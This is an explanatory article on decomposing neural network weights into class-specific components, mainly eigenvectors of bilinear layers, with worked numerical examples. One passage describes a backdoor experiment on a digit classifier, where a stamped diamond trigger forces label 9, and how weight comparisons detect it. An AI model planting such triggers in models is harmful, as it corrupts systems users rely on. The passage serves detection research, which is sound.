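# Class-specific components in decompositions of neural network weights

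## How a classifier's weights produce a score for each class

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Their numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. A decomposition writes those weights, exactly or approximately, as a sum of simpler parts called components. A class-specific component is one that belongs to a single class, though "belongs" is hard to define.

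Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks reach their outputs, look for such components because whole layers are too coarse and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). That review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divides reverse engineering into splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess, so a bad split undermines the later steps. It also notes that most recent work splits activations, the numbers that pass through a network on a given input. Activations interact with a network's mechanisms, but the weights, together with the fixed operations between them, carry those mechanisms out.

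### From pixels to ten logits

The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998). Each image is a 28-by-28 grid of grey levels, or 784 numbers, and belongs to one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

Hundreds of papers have reused the dataset's test images, so reported accuracies may be unreliable. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the dataset's makers had prepared but never distributed. A convolutional network misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The ranking of classifiers mostly held up, which Yadav and Bottou attribute to everyone comparing classifiers on the same digits. An error rate near 1% is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage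 points either way, but when two classifiers are tested on the same images, four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to show that one is worse. Comparing a network before and after removing a component is a paired comparison of this kind, so it can also detect small differences.

The simplest classifier for these images gives each class its own 784 weights, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. With one constant per class, that makes 7,850 numbers, and LeCun and colleagues measured an error rate of 12%. Each weight belongs to exactly one class, so the weights are already decomposed by class. Adding a hidden layer of 300 units between the pixels and the scores reduced the error rate to 4.7%, but all ten classes then use the same 300 units, so the weights no longer separate cleanly by class.

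Follow an image of a 3 through a network of this second type. A first matrix of weights turns the 784 pixels into a shorter list of numbers. Then comes a nonlinear step. In many networks it sets negative numbers to zero; a bilinear layer instead multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element. The outcome is the last hidden vector, h. The final matrix has ten rows, one per digit, and the network takes the dot product of h with each row, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding. The ten results are the logits, the raw scores that the network gives the classes before it turns them into probabilities. Leaving out any added constants,

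logit of class k = u_k · h

where u_k is the row for class k. This row is the readout direction of the class (many papers say "unembedding direction"), since the logit grows as h extends further along it.

Suppose a network has two hidden activations, h = (2, 1), and three classes. The readout directions are (1, 1) for the digit 3, (1, 0) for 5 and (0, 1) for 8. Their dot products with h give logits of 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so the network classifies the input as a 3.

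Readout directions may overlap, as (1, 1) and (1, 0) do here. LeCun and colleagues even arranged it on purpose in LeNet-5, their best-known network. They set its output vectors by hand to small stylised bitmaps of the characters, so that classes people easily confuse, such as the letter O and zero, had similar vectors. (LeNet-5 scored a class by the distance between h and the class's vector instead of a dot product, but the idea carries over.)

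### Only differences between logits count

A network usually turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 give 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and so probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by the same factor, e^10, which cancels in the division.

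*Softmax regression*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, points out that adding one vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, because every logit moves by the same amount, the dot product of that vector with h. The network's predictions therefore don't fully determine its readout directions. According to the same notes, penalising the size of the weights during training removes the ambiguity. If the penalty is on squared size, it favours the version in which the readout directions sum to zero.

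Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a component that raises the logit of 3 by two points has the same effect on the prediction as one that lowers the other nine by two points. This makes it harder to identify "the part that recognises 3s". In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied a network with only two outputs, True and False. They decomposed its weights along the difference between the two outputs, which they called "the only meaningful direction before the softmax".

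Their MNIST network correctly classified a badly drawn 5, although the parts of the weights that raise scores gave about equal support to 5, 6 and 8, all of which the drawing somewhat resembles. 5 got the highest score because the parts that lower scores suppressed it far less than 6 and 8. The parts that raise the logit of 5 therefore don't explain the correct classification on their own.

### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

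The smallest useful piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors. Each of its entries is one number from the first vector times one number from the second. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Multiplying an input by this matrix takes the input's dot product with (3, 1) and scales (1, 2) by the result. For the input (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and the output is (4, 8). In the usual shorthand, the matrix "reads" the direction (3, 1) and "writes" the direction (1, 2).

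The input (1, −3) gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the output is zero. Two vectors whose dot product is zero are orthogonal, or at right angles. An input that lies along one of them adds nothing to a component that takes the dot product with the other, so orthogonal components do not count the same part of an input twice. However, a space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, so a 300-dimensional space has room for at most 300.

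The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose reading directions are orthogonal to one another, as are their writing directions. Each term has a strength, its singular value, which is never negative. For the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), one term has reading direction (0, 1), writing direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and the other has reading direction (1, 0), writing direction (0, 1) and strength 1. Dropping the weaker term leaves the rank-one matrix closest to the original. This makes the SVD well suited to compression, though less obviously to understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues report that methods in this family no longer dominate the study of activations in language models, chiefly because they cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions. Networks may well represent more features than that.

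A matrix is symmetric if the entry in row i and column j always equals the entry in row j and column i. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so. By the spectral theorem, every symmetric matrix of real numbers has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so these two orthogonal vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and −1.

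The reason to care is that a bilinear layer adds to each logit a quantity of the form x^T Q x, where x is the layer's input and Q is a symmetric matrix. The expression means: multiply every pair of input entries together, weight each product by the matching entry of Q, and add. If x is (a, b) and Q is the matrix just given, the result is

a² + 4ab + b² = 3(a + b)²/2 − (a − b)²/2

On the left, the middle term multiplies the two inputs together. On the right, each eigenvector contributes a separate squared term. The first can only raise the score, and the second can only lower it.

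Orthogonality also makes the decomposition unique, up to the signs of the vectors, as long as no two strengths are equal. Without it, the same matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and choosing among them requires a further criterion.

### Three senses of "class-specific"

A component may be derived from a class, meaning that it was computed from that class's readout direction. This is true by construction, whatever the component does. A component may also be needed for a class, meaning that the network requires it only on images of that class. Or it may affect only one class, meaning that removing it changes only that class's score.

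The last of these needs some care because softmax makes each class's probability depend on every logit, so probabilities will not work as the score. In the small example above, lowering the logit for class 3 from 3 to 1 raises the probability of class 5 from 0.24 to 0.58, even though the logit for class 5 stays the same. Logits work better, but adding the same constant to all of them does not change the probabilities. A stricter version therefore requires that removing the component change one logit relative to the rest and leave the differences among the others unchanged.

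Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction between what causes a component to become active and what effects it has downstream once active. Whether a component is needed for a class depends mostly on which inputs activate it, while whether it affects only one class depends entirely on its downstream effects.

A component derived from one class can respond most strongly to images of another, even in a small MNIST network. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, computed eigenvectors from the readout direction of the digit 1. The three images that most strongly activated the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue were all 4s. Another eigenvector for the digit 1, with a negative eigenvalue, responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and they expect it to cancel the mistaken support that a 4 would otherwise lend to the answer "1". If they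 are right, much of the pair's effect is on images of 4s. Strong activation is weaker evidence of a component's use than a removal experiment would be, but it does show that labeling a component by the class it was derived from can mislead readers about its use.

Single neurons show a similar gap between activity and importance to a class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) introduced a class selectivity index, which is 0 if a neuron's average activity is the same for all classes and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated units by setting their weights to zero, and called selectivity a good predictor of the damage to the worst-hit class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses the same work, is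 less favorable. It puts the correlation at about 0.22 and reports that many highly selective units were unimportant. That correlation seems too weak to infer from a neuron's activity how much a class depends on it.

One unit in those experiments responded to beds, in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. The unit is specialised to an object that appears in more than one class, rather than to a single class.

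### One stroke, several digits

The digits 3, 5 and 8 have much the same curve at the lower right, so a single detector for that curve could serve all three. A decomposition into class-specific components needs some way to handle a detector that several classes share.

This example leaves out the 8 to keep the numbers small. It assumes the network has two input features, the lower curve and a bulge at the upper right that a 3 has and a 5 lacks. The logit of 3 depends on both features, with weights (1, 1), and the logit of 5 depends only on the curve, with weights (1, 0). These two sets of weights are the rows of the weight matrix.

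One option is to copy the curve into both components, so that the first is the whole row for 3 and the second is the whole row for 5. Each component is derived from one class and affects only that class, but the curve appears twice, and looking at one component alone doesn't show that the other also contains it.

Another option is to use one component that reads the curve and raises both logits equally, and a second that reads the bulge and raises only the logit of 3. This is closest to how people would describe the digits in words. But the curve component is a shared component, meaning that it contributes to two classes, so it is not class-specific in the sense of affecting only one. The SVD cannot produce this split because the components' writing directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), are not orthogonal.

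The SVD's terms blend curve and bulge. The stronger term, with strength 1.62, reads the direction (0.85, 0.53), which is mostly curve with a good deal of bulge. The weaker term, with strength 0.62, reads (0.53, −0.85), which is mostly bulge with some curve of the opposite sign. Both terms affect both logits, and neither corresponds to an actual stroke.

All of these sums give the same matrix, and therefore the same logits on every image, so no measurement on the intact network can support one over another. They give different results only when someone removes a component. Removing the shared curve lowers the logits of both 3 and 5, while removing either copy lowers just one.

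## Eigenvectors of one class at a time in bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues decompose the weights separately for each class, so a curve shared by the digits 3 and 5 can appear separately among the components of both. Within a class, the components are orthogonal. The method needs a layer simple enough for each class's logit to be described by a single symmetric matrix.

Lee Sharkey proposed such a layer in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). In language models, bilinear layers perform better than ordinary layers and nearly as well as the best alternatives, and Sharkey pointed out that they are also much easier to analyse mathematically. Pearce and colleagues presented the class-by-class method at an ICML workshop in 2024. They followed it that October with a longer paper, which was published in 2025 at ICLR, like ICML a large machine-learning conference.

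### From the layer to one matrix per class

With W and V for its two linear maps and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, a bilinear layer turns the input x into

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Hidden unit j computes (w_j · x)(r_j · x), where w_j and r_j are the j-th rows of W and V. Expanding this gives a weighted sum of the products of all pairs of input entries. The weights form a matrix, the outer product of w_j and r_j. Stacking the matrices of all the hidden units gives a third-order tensor, with one index for the unit and two for the input entries.

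The logit of class k is the dot product of g(x) with the readout direction u_k. Weighting each unit's table by the matching entry of u_k and adding the tables gives one matrix Q for the class, and the logit is x^T Q x.

Suppose the input is (a, b) and there are two hidden units. Unit 1 has the row (1, 1) in both W and V, so it computes (a + b)². Unit 2 has (1, 0) in W and (0, 1) in V, so it computes ab. A class with readout direction (1, 2) then has the logit

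(a + b)² + 2ab = a² + 4ab + b²

The first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the second has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the first to twice the second gives a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1, 1).

This matrix is not symmetric, but the asymmetry does not affect the logit. The 3 multiplies ab and the 1 at the lower left multiplies ba, which is the same product, so only their sum of 4 matters. Replacing both with their average gives the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the same logit on every input. In general, any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + M^T)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − M^T)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes zero to x^T M x because its entries cancel in pairs, so it can be discarded. The symmetric part is the interaction matrix Q, to which the spectral theorem applies.

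With eigenvectors v_i of length 1 and eigenvalues λ_i, the logit becomes

x^T Q x = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)²

The matrix in this example is the symmetric matrix decomposed earlier, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. For the input (2, 1), its two squared terms give 13.5 − 0.5 = 13. Computing the layer's output directly also gives 13, with 9 from unit 1 and 2 × 2 from unit 2.

Each eigenvector contributes its own term, with no cross terms. Keeping the k terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the closest k-term approximation to Q. But an eigenvalue is only a rough guide to importance, because an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue adds little if real images hardly overlap with it. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues also ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution over images, and the top one usually had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue.

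Their digit networks have an embedding matrix before the bilinear layer that turns the 784 pixels into 300 numbers, the x in the formula. Each digit therefore has 300 eigenvectors, for a total of 3,000. To view an eigenvector as an image, they map it back to pixels through the embedding weights.

If the layer has biases (added constants), appending a 1 to the input absorbs them into the matrices. The layer's outputs then include linear and constant terms as well as products of inputs. Most of the experiments left biases out because they did not improve accuracy. Without biases, a one-layer network gives the same logits for x and −x.

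### What the square does

Since (v · x)² is never negative, the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a term raises or lowers the logit. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but they tend to match strokes that would make the image a different digit, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 has its horizontal bar. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 matches a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9.

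Pearce and colleagues also examined a 2 that their network misclassified as a 7. Its flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the more curved patterns for 2. The negative eigenvectors had little effect here, although the classification of the badly drawn 5 had depended on them.

The square also removes the sign of the overlap, so an eigenvector and its negative are the same component, and an input that matches the pattern has the same effect as one that matches its negative. For example, the direction (1, −1) gives (a − b)² for an input (a, b). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. This is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

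An eigenvector can detect an edge if it is positive on one side of a line and negative on the other. It gives a large value when only one side is bright and a value close to zero when both are equally bright. The networks trained on clothing images have many eigenvectors like this, including one at the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers.

An eigenvector that belongs to one class can still mix several patterns within that class. For example, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 has positive and negative regions that match 1s with different slants, and 1s with either slant raise the logit. Pearce and colleagues suggested that if each digit filled only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector would probably combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters.

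### One class, or one class against others

The derivation works for any direction in the output space, including directions that don't correspond to a single class. Since Q depends linearly on the direction, the direction u_A − u_B, which contrasts class A with class B, has the interaction matrix Q_A − Q_B. The eigenvectors of this matrix and their relative strengths may differ from those of either class.

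The class in the example, A, can be compared with a rival class B, whose readout direction (1, 0) gives the logit (a + b)². The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) matter equally for choosing between A and B, although (1, 1) looks three times as important for A alone, with an eigenvalue of 3 against −1. B has an eigenvalue of 2 along (1, 1), so two thirds of A's effect along that direction raises both logits equally and cannot influence the choice. Subtracting B's logit from A's leaves 2ab, which has eigenvalues 1 and −1 along the two directions.

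Pearce and colleagues ran into the same problem in a one-layer language model they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The classes in a language model are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and this model had 4,096. When they decomposed the readout direction of "swim", the leading eigenvectors responded to grammar that would suit any verb. They then subtracted the average readout direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat". One positive eigenvector of the difference responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest positive eigenvector still mixed two contexts, "love to" and putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

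Another reason to prefer contrasts is that a single class's eigenvectors depend partly on something that doesn't affect the network's predictions. Adding the same vector to every readout direction leaves the predictions unchanged, but it adds the same matrix to every class's Q, which can change all the eigenvectors. The added vector cancels in a contrast.

This probably matters little for the digit networks. They were trained with weight decay, a penalty on weight size that favours readout directions summing to zero. If the ten directions do sum to zero, the average of the other nine is −u_k/9, so the contrast between class k and that average is u_k multiplied by 10/9, which gives the same eigenvectors as u_k alone. With thousands of tokens, the choice of which other tokens to subtract still matters, because contrasting "swim" with other verbs is a narrower comparison than contrasting it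 with the whole vocabulary.

### Digits and clothes

The main experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same size and format but shows ten types of clothing instead of digits. The networks had an embedding, one bilinear layer and a readout. Many of the leading digit eigenvectors look like whole digits (0, 2, 3 and 6), while others emphasise part of a digit (4 and 5). The clothing eigenvectors concentrate on edges around necks, sleeves and trouser legs.

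To find out how many of the eigenvectors the network needs, Pearce and colleagues kept only the strongest few for each digit and measured accuracy. With ten per digit, counting both positive and negative ones, accuracy fell by less than 1%. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. In the longer paper, they repeated the test on networks of several widths and reported that keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by 0.01%, about one test image in 10,000.

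About 100 of the 3,000 eigenvectors account for nearly all of the network's accuracy, which is good evidence that the matrices are simpler than their size suggests. It is weaker evidence about single classes, because the test reduced the sets of eigenvectors for all ten digits at once. An eigenvector from the set for 3 might matter mostly because it keeps the network from classifying an 8 as a 3, and measuring overall accuracy would not show this.

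They also trained networks from different random starting points and compared eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Between networks of equal size, the leading eigenvector for a digit had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, averaged over digits and five runs, and the similarity was higher in wider networks. The workshop paper instead compared each eigenvector of a 300-dimensional network with its best match in other networks. For the top five or so eigenvectors per digit, the similarity was around 0.9 in networks of the same size, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in networks with 30 dimensions.

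These figures are far above chance, since two random directions among 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But smooth patterns in the middle of an image overlap anyway, so random directions are too weak a baseline. The result shows that training reliably produces much the same eigenvectors, which is necessary for a method of interpreting weights. However, all the networks learned from the same images, so the agreement could reflect the data as much as how networks represent digits.

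Whether the eigenvectors show recognizable patterns depends heavily on how the network was trained. Without regularization, many had large values at the edge of the image, where pixels are almost never on, a sign that the network had fitted a few odd training images. Adding random noise during training removed most of these edge values. In the workshop paper, noise before every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the eigenvectors smoother but lowered accuracy somewhat. A network trained with both was about as accurate as one trained with neither, so networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how readable their eigenvectors are.

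In the longer paper, noise on the input concentrates each eigenvector on fewer pixels, while weight decay reduces the number of eigenvectors that matter and has little effect on their appearance. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels produced several eigenvectors for the same pattern at different positions. The number of components for a class therefore depends partly on how much the position of its images varies, as well as on how many distinct strokes it has.

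### Two layers, and the trouble with more

With two bilinear layers, the method starts at the output and works backwards. Decomposing the second layer for one class gives a set of eigenvectors, which are directions in the output of the first layer. Each of these can serve as a readout direction for the first layer, with its own interaction matrix and its own eigenvectors. The logit becomes

Σ_i λ_i (Σ_j μ_ij (v_ij · x)²)²

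where λ_i is the eigenvalue of second-layer eigenvector i, and the μ_ij and v_ij are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors it leads to in the first layer.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on MNIST. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the branch under the positive eigenvalue led to first-layer eigenvectors with sharp lines specific to a 6, while the branch under the negative one included vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggested that an image only roughly like a 6 would match the vague shapes and lower the logit, while a true 6 would also match the sharp lines strongly enough to overcome this. This reading of the pictures is plausible, but they did not test it by removing either branch.

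The obstacle is the number of branches, which equals the network's width raised to the power of its depth. A network with 300 dimensions has 300 eigenvectors per class after one layer, 90,000 after two and 27 million after three. Pearce and colleagues thought the full tree would be useful mainly in small models.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided the tree by simplifying all the layers together. Their algorithm first rewrites the layers so that each one up to the readout preserves lengths. It then finds the directions between layers that contribute most to the whole network and drops the weakest. The computation required grows in proportion to depth and with the fourth power of width.

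Dooms and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, since most of their weight was on products of an input with a constant. The researchers could therefore take the last layer's eigenvectors for each digit and trace them back to the pixels as though the earlier layers were linear. The leading eigenvectors look like typical digits. This shortcut may not work for deeper networks with more interaction between layers, which Dooms and colleagues expected to be harder to interpret.

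### Features inside language models

In a deep language model, the middle layers are too far from the output for token readout directions to help much. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that learn many directions, called features, with only a few active on any input. They then tested how well one or two eigenvectors of a feature's interaction matrix could predict that feature's activity.

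They tested three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activity. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. One hand-picked feature was active after a negation such as "not" and raised the scores of words like "good" and "safe". Its matrix had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A word with negative sentiment alone affects both terms about equally, so they cancel. The positive term outweighs the negative one only when the word is combined with a negation. This has the same form as the contrast 2ab in the small example.

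The figures also depend on how long the autoencoder trained. In the largest model, training the autoencoder sixteen times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. The simplicity thus depends partly on which features are decomposed, and those features come from data, although the method was meant to use only weights.

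### Whether bilinear layers learn separable parts

An eigendecomposition always returns orthogonal parts, even if the network didn't learn separate parts. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argued that bilinear layers do tend to learn separate parts, and that this makes it easier to remove one ability without harming another.

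Their theory considers a layer that learns to match a target matrix. It follows training in the limit of infinitely small steps, and assumes that the learned matrix lines up with the singular vectors of the target. The strength c_i of each term then follows its own equation,

dc_i/dt = −(a_i² + b_i²)(c_i − s_i)

where s_i is the strength of that term in the target, and a_i and b_i measure how much of the layer's weights already lie along its directions. No other term's strength appears, so changing one target strength to zero would remove that term and leave the others alone. The assumption does much of the work. Nema and colleagues justify it by the usual behaviour of networks that start from very small weights, and they offer no guarantee outside that setting.

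In the main experiment, networks learned the sum of two functions of an input divided into three blocks. One function multiplied entries of block 1 by entries of block 2, and the other multiplied entries of block 2 by entries of block 3. The aim was to make the network forget the first function and retain the second, even though both use block 2. In the bilinear network, the active hidden units specialised in one function or the other. Removing the units that mattered most for the first function eliminated nearly all of it and preserved more than 90% of the second. In a network with ReLU, the nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero, most units served both functions, and removing them damaged both.

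The comparison favours the bilinear network because both functions are sums of products, which is what a bilinear layer computes. In a simpler test with two product functions, SwiGLU and GeGLU, two common gated layers with a nonlinearity, also kept the functions separate. That suggests the multiplication matters more than the lack of a nonlinearity. The two functions in the main experiment also share an input but no product of inputs, so their interaction matrices are orthogonal from the start. Digits that share a stroke, by contrast, also share products of pixels. Nema and colleagues caution that results on algebraic tasks may not carry over to perception.

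Experiments on images give better evidence that a class's matrix reflects what the network has learned about that class. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, measured the cosine similarity between tensors from different moments in training, after removing differences that do not affect the output. The measure works on the whole tensor or on one class's slice, which is that class's interaction matrix with biases included.

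Researchers trained a one-layer bilinear network on the house-number digits 0 to 4, then introduced the other digits one at a time. The slice for 9 changed completely when 9s were added to the training data. It went back to resembling the earlier slices when the researchers removed the 9s, and changed again when they put them back. In another run, they stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the training images and labelled those images 9. The network learned to classify marked images as 9, with a 96% success rate, but this could not be detected from its accuracy on unmarked images.

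Each measure's score was how much more similar the network's states were within each period, before or after the tampering, than between the two periods. Comparing outputs on unmarked images scored 0.09, comparing the whole tensor scored 0.24, and comparing only the slice for class 9 scored 0.43. The weights for one class can therefore reveal a change that ordinary testing misses. The experiment did not identify which eigenvectors carried the change.

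### What bilinear layers cost

Bilinear layers are easier to analyse, but that is of limited use if nobody wants to train networks with them. They are usually compared with SwiGLU, which many current language models use. SwiGLU differs only in applying a smooth nonlinear function to the output of one of the two linear maps before multiplying the two outputs.

| Comparison | Bilinear | Alternative |
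|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues: TinyStories, loss after equal passes through the data (lower is better) | 1.337 | 1.321 (SwiGLU) |
| Pearce and colleagues: TinyStories, loss after equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 (SwiGLU) |
| Dooms and colleagues: house numbers, three layers, accuracy | 85.4% | 87.3% (ReLU) |

The language models in the table had about 30 million parameters. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, so it had no advantage when both models trained for the same amount of time. On house numbers, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points behind at every depth from one to four layers.

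Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues base part of their case for competitive performance on a 2026 comparison of language models with roughly 500 million parameters. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Replacing the softmax in the attention layers (the parts that move information between words) with a product of two linear patterns increased the data needed to reach the same loss by about 4%. The model with the new attention also had about 10% more parameters, and smaller models of the same design did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited standard attention at that size. After allowing for these issues, the estimate ranged from 15% worse to 10% better than standard attention. Bilinear layers themselves seem to reduce language model performance only slightly, if at all, but none of the models in these comparisons was close to the size of a leading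 commercial model.

### Why the method needs this kind of layer

The derivation requires every logit to be a sum of products of two inputs. In a ReLU layer, the set of active hidden units changes with the input, so no single matrix Q gives the logit for every input. The nonlinearity in SwiGLU's gate has a similar effect because it adds products of three or more inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name the same restriction as the main limitation of their own measure, since it excludes most leading architectures.

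One way around this is to convert an existing model to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, by gradually making the activation function in its SwiGLU layers linear. After training on 400 million more tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy trained on the same text, and the gap was still narrowing. The decomposition applies exactly to the converted model, which differs somewhat from the original.

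Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximated a network without changing it. They derived formulas for the quadratic function closest to a given layer, assuming that the layer's inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. For MNIST, they started from such a fit and refined it on artificial images that mimic the digits. The quadratic accounted for over 95% of the variation in the outputs of a ReLU network, and its leading eigenvector for the digit 3 came to look like a 3 during training. However, the eigenvectors describe only the approximation, so they don't explain the few percent of variation that the quadratic misses.

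A third approach is to design a nonlinearity that disturbs the eigenvectors as little as possible. Abohwo and Mosen (2025) proposed one in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. Their gate compresses large values, so an input of 2 comes out as about 1 and an input of 10 as about 1.7. With this gate, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for a bilinear layer and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On MNIST, all three were within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

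The most important eigenvectors, computed from the weights as though the gate were absent, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. Their images still look like digits, but with the gate in place, the sum of λ_i (v_i · x)² no longer equals the logit, so the layer loses the exact link between eigenvector and score that was the reason for choosing a bilinear layer.

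## What orthogonality hides when classes share a feature

The eigenvectors for a single digit are orthogonal to one another, but an eigenvector for 3 can be at any angle to an eigenvector for 5. The two come from different matrices, and the spectral theorem guarantees orthogonality only among eigenvectors of the same matrix. Pearce and colleagues note in an appendix that eigenvectors from different output directions will overlap.

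When both digits use the same lower curve, it appears as the same eigenvector in both lists only if it is orthogonal to everything else each digit uses. Strokes in real handwriting rarely meet this condition.

### When two classes can have the same eigenvectors

Two matrices M and N commute if MN = NM. Two symmetric matrices have a common orthonormal eigenbasis (a full set of orthogonal unit vectors that are eigenvectors of both) exactly when they commute.

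Suppose first that M and N have a common eigenbasis v_1, ..., v_n, with Mv_i = α_i v_i and Nv_i = β_i v_i. Then MNv_i and NMv_i both equal α_i β_i v_i. Every vector is a linear combination of the v_i, so MN = NM.

Now suppose that MN = NM. Pick an eigenvalue α of M and let E be the set of all vectors v for which Mv = αv. For any v in E,

M(Nv) = N(Mv) = α(Nv)

so Nv is in E too. N therefore maps E into itself. It is still symmetric there, so by the spectral theorem E has an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors of N. These are also eigenvectors of M, as is every nonzero vector in E. Repeating this for the other eigenvalues of M gives more such vectors. The sets for different eigenvalues are orthogonal and together span the whole space, so the collected vectors form a common eigenbasis. For ten classes, the same argument works if every pair of matrices commutes.

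This condition is strict. If s and p are two features, meaning directions in the layer's input that each stand for one pattern, then multiplying the matrices ss^T and pp^T gives (s·p)sp^T in one order and (s·p)ps^T in the other. These products are equal only if s and p are orthogonal or lie along the same line.

Trained weights never satisfy such a condition exactly, but there are approximate versions of the theorem. According to *Making Laplacians commute* (2013), symmetric matrices that almost have a common eigenbasis almost commute, and matrices that almost commute are close to matrices that commute exactly. *Randomized Joint Diagonalization of Symmetric Matrices* (2022) adds that the change needed to make a pair commute goes to zero as MN − NM does, whatever the size of the matrices. It also suggests a practical test for a family of matrices by trying to diagonalize them all together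 and seeing whether this nearly works.

### Three classes and one shared feature

A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. The input has three entries, and there are three features of length 1:

s = (1, 0, 0)

p = (1/2, √3/2, 0)

t = (1/2, 0, √3/2)

Class A uses the features s and p, so its interaction matrix Q is ss^T + pp^T and its logit is (s·x)² + (p·x)². Class B uses s and t, so its matrix is ss^T + tt^T. Class C has Q = 0, so its logit is always zero. The shared feature s raises the logits of A and B equally, which helps to separate them from C. If A and B were the only classes, s would not affect the predictions.

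The angle between s and p is 60 degrees (cosine 1/2), and so is the angle between s and t. A's matrix has the rows (5/4, √3/4, 0), (√3/4, 3/4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its nonzero eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The top eigenvector is (s + p)/√3, or about (0.87, 0.5, 0), and the second eigenvector is s − p, or about (0.5, −0.87, 0).

Both eigenvectors mix s and p, so neither matches a single feature. The top one lies halfway between s and p, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. The second has a cosine of 0.5 with s and −0.5 with p. The feature s is therefore split between the two eigenvectors.

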